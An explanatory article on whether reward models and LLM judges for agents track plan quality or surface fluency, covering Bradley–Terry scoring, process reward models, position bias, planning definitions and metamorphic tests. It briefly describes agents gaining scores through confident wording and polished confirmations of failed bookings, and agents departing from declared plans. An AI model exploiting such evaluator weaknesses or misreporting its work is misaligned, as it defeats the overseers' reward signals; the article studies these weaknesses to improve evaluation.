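# Do reward models recognise good plans in LLM agents?

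## Agents, trajectories and the models that score them

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the output of another model. Developers of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, began using reward models in training as substitutes for human raters. People compare a limited number of answers, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. It can then score answers that no person has read.

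Developers now apply the same method to LLM agents. An agent is a language model that acts in steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a booking system, reading the results and choosing its next action. Scoring an agent means scoring a plan, a sequence of actions intended to reach a goal, and a method developed for single answers may not do this well. A high score may reflect the quality of the whole plan, or it may reflect features visible in individual steps, such as fluent wording and correctly formatted tool calls.

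### A short trajectory

Suppose a user asks an agent to arrange a trip to Lyon, arriving before noon on 14 May, with one night in a hotel, for no more than €200 in total. The agent makes four tool calls.

| Step | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search trains to Lyon, 14 May, arrival before 12:00 | 06:30 train, arrives 08:40, €60; 08:04 train, arrives 10:02, €95 |
| 2 | Book the 08:04 train | Confirmed, €95, no refunds |
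| 3 | Search hotels in Lyon, one night, 14 May | Cheapest room €118 |
| 4 | Book the €118 room | Confirmed, €118 |

The agent then reports both bookings. Every call is valid and the final message is true, but the trip costs €213, when it would have cost €178 with the earlier train.

A trajectory is the full record of an agent's attempt at a task, including the user's messages, the agent's text, the tool calls and their results. Anthropic's engineering guidance on evaluating agents distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the attempt ends. For example, if an agent writes that it has booked a flight, that message is part of the trajectory, while the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. *AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes the same structure mathematically. A task starts with an instruction and a first observation,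 after which actions and observations alternate. The agent chooses each action based on everything before it, and the environment gives a reward only at the last step.

An agent may write out its plan before the first call (find a train, find a hotel, check the total, book both), or the plan may be only implicit in the order of the calls. A written plan can also differ from what the agent does. If the Lyon agent had begun with that list, it would have planned to check the total but then booked the train before it knew the price of a room. An evaluator that gave credit for the list would be rewarding a plan the agent didn't follow.

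### Scalar reward models

Here, "evaluator" means any model that scores or compares trajectories. The standard kind is the scalar reward model, which gives a single number to a response or trajectory. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual way to build one. Developers take a language model and add a small layer that converts its internal state at the end of the text into a single number, r. They train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with each pair labelled to show which response the rater preferred.

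A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the numbers to the labels:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If the model gives response A a score of 2.0 and response B a score of 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 0.82. Training minimises a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. If the rater chose A, the penalty is 0.20. If the rater chose B, to which the model gave a probability of 0.18, the penalty is 1.70, and training narrows the gap between the scores and eventually puts B above A.

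The formula uses only the difference between scores. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same 0.82, so a score means little by itself. Training compares only responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't put scores for different prompts on a common scale. The labels also record only which response won, not why. If the correct response in most training pairs is also the better written one, a model can predict the labels from correctness, writing quality or a mixture of the two, and the training loss will be nearly the same in each case.

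### Critiques, prompts and scores for steps

Other evaluators differ from the scalar reward model in what they take in and what they return.

| Evaluator | Input | Output | Training for the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | One response or trajectory | One number | Preference pairs |
| Generative reward model | Usually two candidates | A written critique, then a preference | Preference data, often with reasoning |
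| LLM judge | One or two candidates, with instructions | A score or a preference, usually with an explanation | None |
| Process reward model (PRM) | A trajectory up to a given step | One score per step | Labels or estimated values for steps |

An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to evaluate answers. Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt from MT-Bench, a test of chat assistants. The judge has to compare two answers on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, briefly explain the comparison, and then choose A, B or a tie. A generative reward model does similar work, but unlike an LLM judge, it has had its weights adjusted to predict preferences. Some authors, including Lambert, use the two names almost interchangeably, but the difference matters when studying what an evaluator has learned.

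Process reward models come from work on mathematical reasoning, where a long solution can go wrong at any line. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, describe the basic form as a function that takes the problem and the steps so far and returns a score between 0 and 1. Generative versions first write out a check of the step, and their score is often the probability of the word "yes" relative to "no".

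The number's meaning depends on the training labels. Lambert notes that the usual labels record whether a step is correct, which need not be the same as whether the solution is on the right path. For example, the call to book the 08:04 train is valid and the train arrives before noon, so a person who labels one step at a time could reasonably mark it as correct. Xia and colleagues instead estimated the value of each intermediate state from rollouts, which are continuations sampled from that state, and trained the model to predict their average final reward. The state after step 2 has a low value under that definition, because €95 is spent and no room costs less than €118, so every continuation breaks the budget.

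Outcome scoring considers only the end of an attempt, such as whether the final answer is right, the bookings exist and the total is below €200. An outcome reward model learns from these labels, which, as Lambert points out, don't reflect reasoning errors along the way. Process scoring evaluates the intermediate steps. An evaluator that receives the entire trajectory and returns one verdict can in principle use both kinds of evidence, but the verdict doesn't show which kind it used.

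### One at a time or side by side

A pointwise evaluator scores each trajectory separately, while a pairwise evaluator compares two trajectories and picks the better one. Scalar reward models are pointwise, but researchers can test them on pairs by comparing the two scores. The usual measure in both cases is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the evaluator prefers the trajectory labelled better, and random guessing gives 50%.

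Neither protocol is clearly superior. In a direct comparison, the judge does not need to keep an absolute scale consistent, but irrelevant differences seem to become more salient. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, added distractor features to answers, meaning attributes that an LLM judge favours but that do not improve the answer. Pairwise preferences flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% for absolute scores.

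Pairwise judging is also prone to position bias, a tendency to choose a candidate for its place in the prompt. This can be tested by presenting the same pair in both orders. A judge that picks the first candidate each time has chosen two different winners, so at least one verdict must be wrong. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, ran this test on summaries of 200 newspaper articles, with four judges and 1,200 pairs per judge in each prompt layout. When the judges had to choose a winner, between 24% and 53% of the verdicts flipped, depending on the judge and the layout. The judges usually favoured the summary next to the article, so moving the article in the prompt could reverse the bias. The summaries were very similar in content and length, and Zarei and colleagues interpret the results as showing that judges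 rely on position when they find little difference in quality. Allowing ties and having the judge consider separate criteria first cut the disagreement between orders by 44% to 65%.

Order effects differ a great deal between settings. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports contradictory verdicts on 78.7% of pairs for one small judge, GPT-4o-mini, on one set of long texts. On the trajectories of coding agents, *AgentLens* (2026) found that order mattered less than the choice of judge. Its judges score the second agent's advantage over the first, so the effect of order can be separated from the real difference between the agents. If agent B scores +3 when it comes second, and agent A scores −1 when A comes second, half the difference between the two scores (2) is B's real advantage and half their sum (1) is a bonus for the second slot. Two judges from different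 model families picked different winners in 23% of comparisons, and in 18% of all comparisons each preferred the agent from its own family.

The standard remedy for position bias is to judge every pair in both orders and average the results. This removes the advantage of appearing in a particular position, but it doesn't make the judge better at telling which candidate is better. A judge that always chooses the first candidate scores exactly 50%. One that changes its choice on 40% of pairs when the order is swapped, and is right on 90% of the others, scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 74%. A judge that never changes its choice and is right on 74% of pairs gets the same score, so the averaged accuracy doesn't separate inconsistency from consistent error. Pointwise scoring avoids the effect of candidate order, but *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) shows that LLM judges working from a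 rubric are sensitive to the order in which the prompt lists the possible scores.

### What the scores are for

The simplest use of a scoring model is best-of-N, which samples N attempts and keeps the one with the highest score. The model that produced the attempts does not change. Xia and colleagues let an agent attempt each task five times and had an evaluator choose. Over nine agent tasks, the average result rose from 52.7 for a single attempt to 61.5 when their reward model, trained on rollout values, made the choice. When an untrained LLM judge with 8 billion parameters chose instead, the average was 52.1, no better than a single attempt.

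Developers also use scores to filter training data, keeping the highest-scoring attempts as examples for the next round of training. Reinforcement learning uses the scores more directly. The evaluator scores the agent's attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. *ArenaRL* (2026) does this with a judge that compares pairs of trajectories in a tournament, viewing each pair in both orders. The resulting ranking provides the reward.

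An evaluator's mistakes have different consequences in these settings. If it scores confident wording too highly, best-of-N selection suffers only when a confident but worse attempt is among the N. Under reinforcement learning, the agent can learn to produce confident wording, and the mistake grows with training.

### From single responses to whole trajectories

Most reward models are trained on preferences between single responses, and the best-known benchmarks also compare single responses. *RewardBench* (2024), the first widely used benchmark for reward models, pairs each prompt with one chosen and one rejected response, covering chat, reasoning and safety. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and in five of them the evaluator must pick the one right response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The sixth domain, on questions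 with several right answers, has its own scoring rule. Models scored about 20 points lower than on the original, and the best in the published table averaged 84.1.

Across 113 reward models, RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with results when each model picked the best of 16 responses to questions in mathematics, coding and other subjects. The scores predicted reinforcement learning results less well. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good models when used for training, and some high scorers did badly because they derived from a different base model than the one being trained.

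In such a test, a response's correctness is closely tied to its wording. One prompt gives a triangle with angles of 27°, 73° and 80° and asks what type it is; a rejected response states that 80° is greater than 90°, an error a reader can see in that one line. The top model's results by domain hint that scoring is harder when the evidence is more spread out. The model scored 98.4 at telling responsive answers from off-topic ones, but 66.3 at checking precise instructions such as "answer without the letter u", where one slip anywhere in the text disqualifies the response.

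In a trajectory the evidence can be much further apart. No single step of the Lyon trip shows the fault. To find it, an evaluator has to add the fare from step 2 to the room price from step 4 and compare the total with the limit in the request, and these figures are separated by tool output and cheerful prose. For this reason, *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Plan-RewardBench, a benchmark in which evaluators compare complete trajectories. A current language model can easily do the sum, but it is uncertain whether a score will reflect it when nothing in the trajectory draws attention to it and four valid calls and a polite closing message all suggest a high mark.

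## What makes one multi-step plan better than another

The Lyon trip is easy to fault because the user set one numerical limit and the agent broke it. Other requests include preferences the user would give up for a lower price, and some plans fail long after the step that caused the failure. Researchers in automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence older than language models, have exact definitions for many of these distinctions, but the definitions need some adapting to fit agents.

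### States, actions and valid plans

A planning problem has five parts:

- S, a set of states. A state is a full description of the situation, such as what the traveller has booked and how much money is left.
- A, a set of actions.
- δ, the transition function. δ(s, a) is the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s. It has no value if s does not permit a.
- s₀, the initial state.
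- G, the goal set, which contains every state that counts as success.

A plan is a sequence of actions a₁, a₂, …, aₙ. It is executable if every action is permitted when its turn comes, so that the states s₁ = δ(s₀, a₁), s₂ = δ(s₁, a₂), …, sₙ = δ(sₙ₋₁, aₙ) all exist. It is valid if it is executable and the last state, sₙ, belongs to G. A problem is solvable if it has at least one valid plan. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) uses these definitions. Researchers usually write such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal notation that lists each action's preconditions and effects, so that software can check any plan exactly.

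A limit such as a budget can be part of the goal or a precondition of an action. In the Lyon trip, the booking site accepted €118 for the room, so the plan was executable, but it was invalid because a state with €213 spent is not in the goal set. If the user had put €200 on a prepaid card, the same limit would have been a precondition, and the site would have refused the last payment.

### Permitted actions, reached goals and cost

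A plan can use only permitted actions and still miss the goal, and Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues measured both kinds of failure. They wrote 50 tasks in ordinary language, each with a hidden PDDL model. Four older models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a cheaper version of each) wrote complete plans under six prompting methods, and a validator checked every action. On the solvable tasks, between 46% and 64% of plans contained an action that was not permitted, depending on the method. Another 2.5% to 9% used only permitted actions but missed the goal. This second kind of failure was more common for some weaker models. With a plain prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite wrote plans that used only permitted actions for 45% of the tasks, but plans that also reached the goal for only 25%. An evaluator that checked only whether the actions were permitted would therefore have passed many plans that missed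 the goal.

Some valid plans are more efficient than others. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues weight all actions equally and score a valid plan by dividing the length of the shortest valid plan by the plan's own length. A plan that uses eight actions when six would do scores 0.75, and an invalid plan scores 0. Of the successful plans, 83% were as short as possible, which suggests that on these tasks the models had much more trouble finding a valid plan than shortening one.

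Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025), in *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*, consider a verdict of valid or invalid too coarse because it treats all failures alike. They measure how much of a plan runs before the first violation, so a ten-action plan whose fourth action is not permitted gets 0.3. In their tests, language models' plans ran for an average of 3.55 actions, while the optimal plans had an average length of 9.47, and 58.3% of the invalid plans broke a rule with their first action. The measure does not capture whether a plan gets closer to the goal, and Armony and colleagues found that invalid plans that kept to the rules rarely did.

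### A conference trip for €500

Suppose an agent must book a hotel and a train for a conference and pay the €120 conference fee. It has €500 on a prepaid card, and all purchases are non-refundable. The available hotels cost €220 and €300, and the trains cost €150 and €160.

| Step | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hotel | €220 (€280 left) | €300 (€200 left) | €220 (€280 left) |
| 2. Train | €150 (€130 left) | €150 (€50 left) | €160 (€120 left) |
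| 3. Fee | €120 (€10 left) | €120, payment refused | €120 (nothing left) |
| Result | Valid, €490 | Invalid | Valid, €500 |

Plan C is valid but costs €10 more than plan A for the same trip. Plan B fails at step 3, when the card payment for the fee is declined, but the mistake is paying €300 for the hotel in step 1. That leaves the agent with €200, and the cheapest train and the fee together cost €270. The agent has reached a dead end, a state it can enter by a permitted action but from which it can no longer achieve the goal.

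The agent might also write a line before each purchase. In plan A, it writes that the hotel costs €220, which is within the €500 budget, and books it. In plan B, it writes that the hotel costs €300, which is within the budget, that guests praise the breakfast and that the venue is ten minutes away on foot, and books it. In both plans, the agent then compares the two trains and takes the cheaper one. Every statement is true, every call is well formed, and the agent checks each price against the budget. After these two steps, an evaluator that judged wording and format would have no reason to prefer plan A, and one that gave credit for detailed reasons might prefer plan B.

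### When neither plan is better

The user may also have preferences that are not conditions. Suppose the user would like to stay close to the venue, but the €220 hotel is across town and another hotel beside the venue costs €230. Plan D combines the €230 hotel with the €150 train and the fee, and costs exactly €500. It is clearly better than plan C, which costs the same and puts the user across town. Plan A is €10 cheaper than plan D, but plan D has the better location.

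One plan dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Plans A and D both dominate plan C, but neither dominates the other. The Pareto front is the set of plans that no other plan dominates. The planning benchmark *MultiZenoTravel* (2023) treats this whole set as the solution to a problem with several objectives. *Optimal Cost-Preference Trade-off Planning with Multiple Temporal Tasks* (2023) does the same for robots, because cost and preference often compete and there may be no plan that is best on both.

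To rank plans A and D, someone has to decide how much the location is worth to the user. If it is worth more than €10, plan D is better. *SAPA* (2011), a paper on a planner that handles both time and cost, lists several ways to combine such criteria, including a weighted sum and a tiered rule under which cost matters only when two plans take equally long. The paper warns that users often cannot state exact weights. Showing them the whole Pareto front may not help, because the number of plans on it can grow exponentially, and people may be unable to say which of two long plans they prefer.

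Two raters may give plans A and D different preference labels while agreeing on every fact about them, so an evaluator whose choice differs from the label has not necessarily misjudged the plan. Comparing A with B, or A with C, is a clearer test of an evaluator, because no reasonable trade-off between price and location reverses the order.

### Grading single actions

*Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) gives each action one of five grades, based on how the action affects the rest of the plan.

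| Grade | Category | Meaning | What the grader must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Non-executable | The action's preconditions do not hold | The current state and the preconditions |
| 0.25 | Dead end | The goal is unreachable from the next state | That every continuation fails |
| 0.5 | Backtracking | The best plan from the next state goes back to an earlier state | The best continuation and the states already visited |
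| 0.75 | Suboptimal | The goal is still reachable, but no optimal plan includes the action | The cost of the best plan with and without the action |
| 1 | Optimal | At least one optimal plan includes the action | The cost of the best plan with and without the action |

A program assigns the grades. It first checks whether the current state permits the action. If so, it works out the next state and runs a planner (software that searches for valid plans) from there. The planner's search method guarantees that any plan it returns is optimal. If no plan exists, the action gets 0.25. If the best plan returns to an earlier state, the action gets 0.5. Otherwise, the action gets 1 if it belongs to an optimal plan and 0.75 if it doesn't.

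Most of these distinctions come down to one quantity. Let h(s) be the lowest cost of reaching the goal from state s, with h(s) infinite if the goal is out of reach. An action with cost c that leads from s to s′ is part of an optimal plan exactly when

c + h(s′) = h(s)

At the start of the conference trip, h is €490. Booking the €220 hotel is optimal because it leaves €270 to pay, and 220 + 270 = 490. In plan C, h is €270 after the agent books the hotel, but the €160 train and the fee come to €280, so the train is suboptimal. The grades are therefore 1, 1, 1 for plan A and 1, 0.75, 1 for plan C. After the €300 hotel, h is infinite because the goal is unreachable. Plan B's train purchase also leads to such a state, so plan B gets 0.25, 0.25, 0.

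A grade of 0 is the only one a grader can assign from a single step, and even then it has to know the current state, which depends on everything the agent has done so far. The other grades depend on what can follow. If the more expensive train in plan C cost €161 instead of €160, the agent could no longer afford the fee and the grade would fall from 0.75 to 0.25, even though the sentence announcing the purchase would be the same.

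Whether an action counts as optimal also depends on how the grader measures cost. Plans A and C each have three actions, so they tie if cost means the number of steps. The scale can also give a more expensive mistake a higher grade. If the €300 hotel were fully refundable, booking it would get 0.5, since the best plan would cancel it and return to the starting state. With a €10 cancellation charge, the agent would end up with €490, which is a new state and just enough for plan A, so the booking would get 0.75. Pisano and Navigli acknowledge that planning has no universally accepted set of action types, and they chose to space the five values evenly.

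They used the grades to produce training data for process reward models, with 984,974 graded steps from 14,714 problems in 11 domains. Some domains include irreversible actions. In *Rooms*, a door breaks when the agent goes through it, and in *Spanner*, the tools wear out after one or two uses. But several other domains stay solvable from almost any state, so dead ends are rare in the data. The program generates examples by following an optimal plan, grading the alternatives at each state and then taking the best action, so it never grades what an agent does after a mistake, such as the train purchase in plan B.

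Armony and colleagues instead label actions by comparing them with a reference plan. An action gets 1 if it matches the reference in the same position, 0.5 if it appears in a different position, 0.25 if it has the right type but the wrong details, 0.125 if only the details are similar, and 0 if it matches nothing. With plan A as the reference, plan B scores 0.25 for the hotel, 1 for the train and 1 for the fee, a total of 2.25. Plan C scores 1, 0.25 and 1, for the same total. The labels measure resemblance, so a fatal €80 difference lowers the score as much as a harmless €10 one. Armony and colleagues also run a validator, which would reject plan B.

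### Acting without knowing everything

A planner has every price before it starts, but an agent usually has to search for prices. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues therefore separate actions that change the world, such as a purchase, from actions that only return information, such as a search. If the optimal plan is the one with the fewest actions and all the facts are already known, it never contains a search, so a plan with a search could never get full marks under the five-way grading.

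A search may be the most valuable step in an agent's trajectory. Suppose the agent has not yet seen any train prices. With the €220 hotel it can afford a train of up to €160, and with the €300 hotel a train of up to €80. If it estimates a 90% chance of finding a train for €160 or less and a 10% chance of finding one for €80 or less, those are also its estimated chances of completing the trip after booking each hotel. Searching for trains first takes one call and lets the agent choose a hotel knowing what the trains cost.

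Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues ran a second set of trials in which the same models acted through tools and a single forbidden action ended the attempt. The models checked the current state before only 7.3% of the actions that changed it. The best success rate was 40%, compared with 77.5% when the models wrote out a complete plan from the task description. The drop was avoidable, because an agent could have read the description, written the same plan and then carried it out. An evaluator that treated every call without a visible effect as waste would give agents even less reason to check.

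Some calls are wasteful, such as repeating a search when nothing has changed, but they can be hard to identify from the plan alone. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) compares a small model's plans for tasks on live websites with plans based on expert annotations. The human plans averaged 3.0 subgoals, while the model's plans in ordinary language averaged 5.5. About 29% of the model's steps had no counterpart in the human plan. One example is a step to search elsewhere if the first search finds no suitable guide to a video game. The agent needs that step only if the first search fails.

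Failed calls need similar care. A call with a misspelt name may return an error and change nothing, so the agent can correct it, but a more serious failure may require a new plan. Aghzal and colleagues let agents choose between continuing from the last successful subgoal and discarding the whole plan. One round of replanning improved task success but made the plans less similar to the human ones. For plans in ordinary language, the share of human steps with an exact counterpart fell from 60.6% to 56.1%. This may be partly because a revised plan need not repeat work already done. Similarity to a plan written in advance is a poor guide to quality once circumstances have changed.

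Users can change the circumstances too. Suppose the agent has booked the €220 hotel when the user cuts the budget to €480. The trip needs at least €490, so the agent is now in a dead end, although its booking was optimal under the original request. Judging the whole trajectory against the final request would wrongly blame the booking. The agent should now tell the user that the trip no longer fits the budget. Language models have been bad at recognising such situations. In experiments by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, the models identified an unsolvable task in only 32 of 360 attempts, and wrongly gave up on a solvable one in just 1 of 1,440.

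Side effects are harder to define, because they count only if the description of the state includes them. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues include a hospital test domain where moving a patient leaves a dirty bed behind, and the PDDL model records this because the bed may be needed later. Everyday requests come with no such model. If the goal mentions only the bookings and the budget, a formal checker could accept a plan that sends six enquiries from the user's email account or leaves a second hotel room on hold, even though the user might not.

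### Good plans that fail and bad plans that work

When an agent has incomplete knowledge, the outcome may not reflect how good its plan was when it wrote it. An agent that books the €300 hotel before looking at trains takes a bad risk, but if the railway then releases an €80 ticket, the trip costs exactly €500 and succeeds. Another agent might check every price and choose plan A, but find that both trains sell out before it can book. A label based on the outcome would rank the lucky agent above the careful one.

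*What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses separate LLM judges to score different aspects of a trajectory, including whether the agent fulfilled the goal, how good its plan was, whether it followed the plan, and how efficiently it worked. These scores can differ, because an agent can reach the goal by a roundabout route or faithfully follow a plan that doesn't solve the user's problem. The judges scored plan quality least consistently. Across repeated runs on the same trajectories, their agreement on it was 0.628, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A more detailed rubric raised this to 0.814, though consistent scores can still be wrong.

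*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) separates the plan from its outcome further. Its plan-quality judge receives the user's goal, the available tools and the initial plan, but not the execution. It scores the plan from 0 to 3, based on whether the plan covers the goal, chooses suitable tools, puts clear steps in a sensible order and avoids unnecessary work. A separate judge also receives the execution and scores how much of the plan the agent carried out.

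Plan-quality scores were at best weakly correlated with success. Oota and colleagues calculated the correlation on 134 simulated household tasks for each combination of model and planning method, and it never exceeded 0.181 and was sometimes slightly negative. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, two methods produced plans with the same average score, 2.84 out of 3, but had different success rates. 64% of tasks succeeded when a dedicated program carried out the plan one step at a time and revised it along the way, compared with 48% when a general-purpose agent received the plan as text.

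At least on these tasks, a score like this cannot be used as a stand-in for success, but the result does not show that the judge cannot recognise a good plan. The average scores are so close to the maximum that the scores vary little, which by itself tends to weaken any correlation. The plans also had to be written before the agent knew where things were, and a sensible plan to fetch a mug from the countertop fails if the mug is in a cupboard.

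Agents also often departed from their plans. Oota and colleagues used a program to check whether general-purpose agents had carried out their declared steps in order, allowing extra actions in between. They tested three models on household, web and software tasks. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task type, between 22% and 45% of runs kept to the plan, and in the ninth only 12% did. Agents kept to longer plans less often. On the household tasks, the share of runs that kept to the plan fell from 37–50% for plans of four or five steps to 5–21% for plans of six or seven. These figures are rough, since two people who checked 100 of the runs agreed on only 71.

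A good initial plan may also get worse as the agent revises it. *PDEU-Bench* (Lai, Song et al., 2026) grades the initial plan and its updates separately. In its 214 everyday tasks, the agent must infer the user's preferences from past conversations. The agent writes a plan before using any tool and must update it after every tool call, including failed ones. An LLM judge checks the initial plan against six criteria, such as whether it covers the goal, orders its steps correctly and respects the constraints. The judge checks each update against six similar criteria, taking into account the previous plan, the latest action and its result.

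Across 15 models, an average of 48.1% of initial plans met all six quality criteria, while 10.1% of runs passed on their updates, which required every update to meet every criterion. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one bad update fails the whole run. An agent with an independent 80% chance of getting each update right would get ten in a row right about 11% of the time. Most updates could therefore be sound even though few runs passed, but one bad revision can be enough to lose a constraint for the rest of the task.

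Lai and colleagues also checked whether the individual tool calls reflected the user's preferences. On average, every call did in 77.5% of runs. They then tried six ways of helping two of the models remember preferences, ranging from a simple reminder to a user profile that the model kept up to date. All six increased the share of good initial plans but made the calls less accurate. With one method, the share of good initial plans from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rose from 15.1% to 48.6%. The share of its runs in which every call respected the user's preferences fell from 90.7% to 82.9%, so an evaluator that looked only at the calls would have recorded a decline.

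## How to tell whether a score follows the plan or its fluency

Researchers can test whether a score follows the plan by changing one thing about a trajectory and scoring it again. In the Lyon trip, for example, the agent would have stayed within the budget if it had booked the 06:30 train instead of the 08:04. An evaluator that recognises good plans should give the cheaper version a higher score, even though the two trajectories read almost identically.

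### Changing one thing at a time

| What changes | Example | What the scores should do |
|---|---|---|
| Only the quality of the whole plan | The agent books the 06:30 train, and the total falls from €213 to €178 | The score rises |
| Only the surface form | The closing message is shorter and less cheerful but reports the same bookings | The score stays about the same |
| Only the request | The user now allows €220 but doesn't want to leave before 08:00 | The 08:04 trip now scores higher than the 06:30 trip |

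An evaluator tracks plan quality if its scores respond correctly to all three changes. Passing one test proves little, because an evaluator that gave every trajectory the same score would also produce scores that never changed with the wording, and one that gave higher scores to lower prices would favour the €178 trip whatever the user had asked for.

The test that changes the request compares two trajectories because a change in one score can be misleading. Bradley–Terry training doesn't put scores for different prompts on a common scale, so a trip could gain two points under a new request because the model scores everything higher under that request. Suppose the 06:30 trip scores 4.0 and the 08:04 trip scores 3.0 under the original request, and they score 5.5 and 6.5 under the new one. Both scores rise, but the order reverses, as it should. The AgentHorizon benchmark also swaps instructions,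 using long recordings of computer use.

Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. The tester may not know the right output for an input, but does know how the output should change when the input changes. *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) generates such tests for LLM judges automatically. Ludwick and Hsiao point out that the expected change depends on what the judge is supposed to measure, since extra detail should lower a score for concision but may raise a score for coverage. Similarly, a longer explanation of the choice of train shouldn't affect a score for the plan, but may affect a score for how well the agent communicates. The edit also has to make only the intended change. If a shorter closing message leaves out the departure time, a lower score may be fair because the user has lost useful information.

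### What accuracy can hide

Benchmarks usually report pairwise accuracy, and an evaluator can get a high figure without considering the whole plan at all. Suppose that in a share q of the pairs, the worse plan also has a visible local flaw, such as a malformed tool call, and that the better plans have no such flaws. An evaluator that notices only local flaws gets all of those pairs right and guesses on the rest, so its accuracy is

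q + (1 − q)/2

It scores 70% when q = 0.4, 80% when q = 0.6, and 90% when q = 0.8, meaning that 80% of the worse plans have a visible flaw. That share is plausible, because a weak agent that chooses a bad plan may also write badly and get its tool calls wrong.

Surface features can also favour the worse plan. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes trajectories in which the agent narrates a plan and ends with a polished confirmation, although the booking has failed. Suppose an evaluator rejects whichever plan has the only visible flaw, and guesses when there is no such plan. If the flawed plan is the worse one in a share q of the pairs and the better one in a share p, the evaluator's accuracy is q + (1 − q − p)/2. With q = 0.2 and p = 0.4, accuracy is 40%, which is worse than guessing. An evaluator could therefore score 80% on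 one benchmark and 40% on another while using the same cue.

You can't work out q or p from accuracy alone. Both stay close to zero for pairs that differ in a single fault but are alike in style, such as those Wang and colleagues include in Plan-RewardBench.

### Scoring solutions without the question

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested how much reward models depend on the question when they score solutions to maths problems. They used four models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters: two PRMs from Skywork, and a PRM and an outcome reward model based on Llama 3.1. For the PRMs, they used the last step's score as the score for the whole solution.

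They sampled 32 solutions per problem, altered the input and measured how far each score moved. Some tests removed the question, the first half of the solution, the second half, or everything except the final answer. Others kept the solution but paired it with a question from another problem, or replaced the numbers in the question with random ones. With the smallest Skywork model, removing the question generally moved the scores least, and leaving only the final answer moved them most. Mismatching the question had a larger effect than removing it, and changing its numbers had a larger effect still.

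Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly check whether a solution is coherent, and that understanding the question matters less than people assume. However, the size of a change in score doesn't show whether the change was a mistake. A solution to the original problem is usually wrong when the numbers in the question change or the solution is paired with a different question, so a good evaluator's score should change a lot. The large changes in those two tests are evidence that the model does take the question into account.

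When the question is missing, no score is clearly right. The evaluator must infer the question from the solution, and a maths solution often reveals it. If a solution begins "the train covers 180 km in 2 hours, so its speed is 90 km/h", the reader can guess what the problem asked and check the division. An agent's trajectory may reveal less. The calls in the Lyon trip show the destination, the date and the noon deadline, but not the €200 limit that the agent broke.

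### Choosing the best solution

Xu and colleagues also used the altered inputs for best-of-N selection. They had the reward model score the candidates without the question, or with a mismatched one, then checked whether the highest-scoring candidate correctly answered the original problem. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged across four maths problem sets.

| Model writing the solutions | Reward model | N | No selection | With question | Without question | Mismatched question |
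|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Skywork PRM, 1.5B | 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Skywork PRM, 7B | 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama outcome model, 8B | 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama PRM, 8B | 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

The 1.5B Skywork model lost only 0.4 points without the question, which Xu and colleagues present as evidence that the question matters little. But selection could not have helped much in that setting. The Qwen model solved 95.7% of GSM8K without it, and choosing among 16 solutions raised the overall average by only 2.1 points. On MATH500, removing the question improved the result from 85.4 to 86.0, a difference of three problems out of 500 that could easily be chance.

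The weaker Llama model leaves more room for improvement. The outcome reward model raised its result by 10.4 points with the question and by 7.4 without it, so removing the question reduced the gain by almost a third. Removing either half of the solution instead reduced the gain by about as much, with averages of 32.2 and 32.6.

Mismatched questions eliminated the gain for both Llama reward models and nearly all of it for the 7B Skywork model. Only the smallest reward model kept about half of its gain. An evaluator that ignored the question would have ranked the solutions as before and kept the whole gain. One that used the question would have had little basis for choosing among the solutions, since almost all of them were wrong for the mismatched question, so its results should be close to those with no selection.

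The best-of-N results therefore support a narrower conclusion than the one in the paper's title. A reward model can rank maths solutions fairly well without seeing the question, but most of these models also used the question when they had it.

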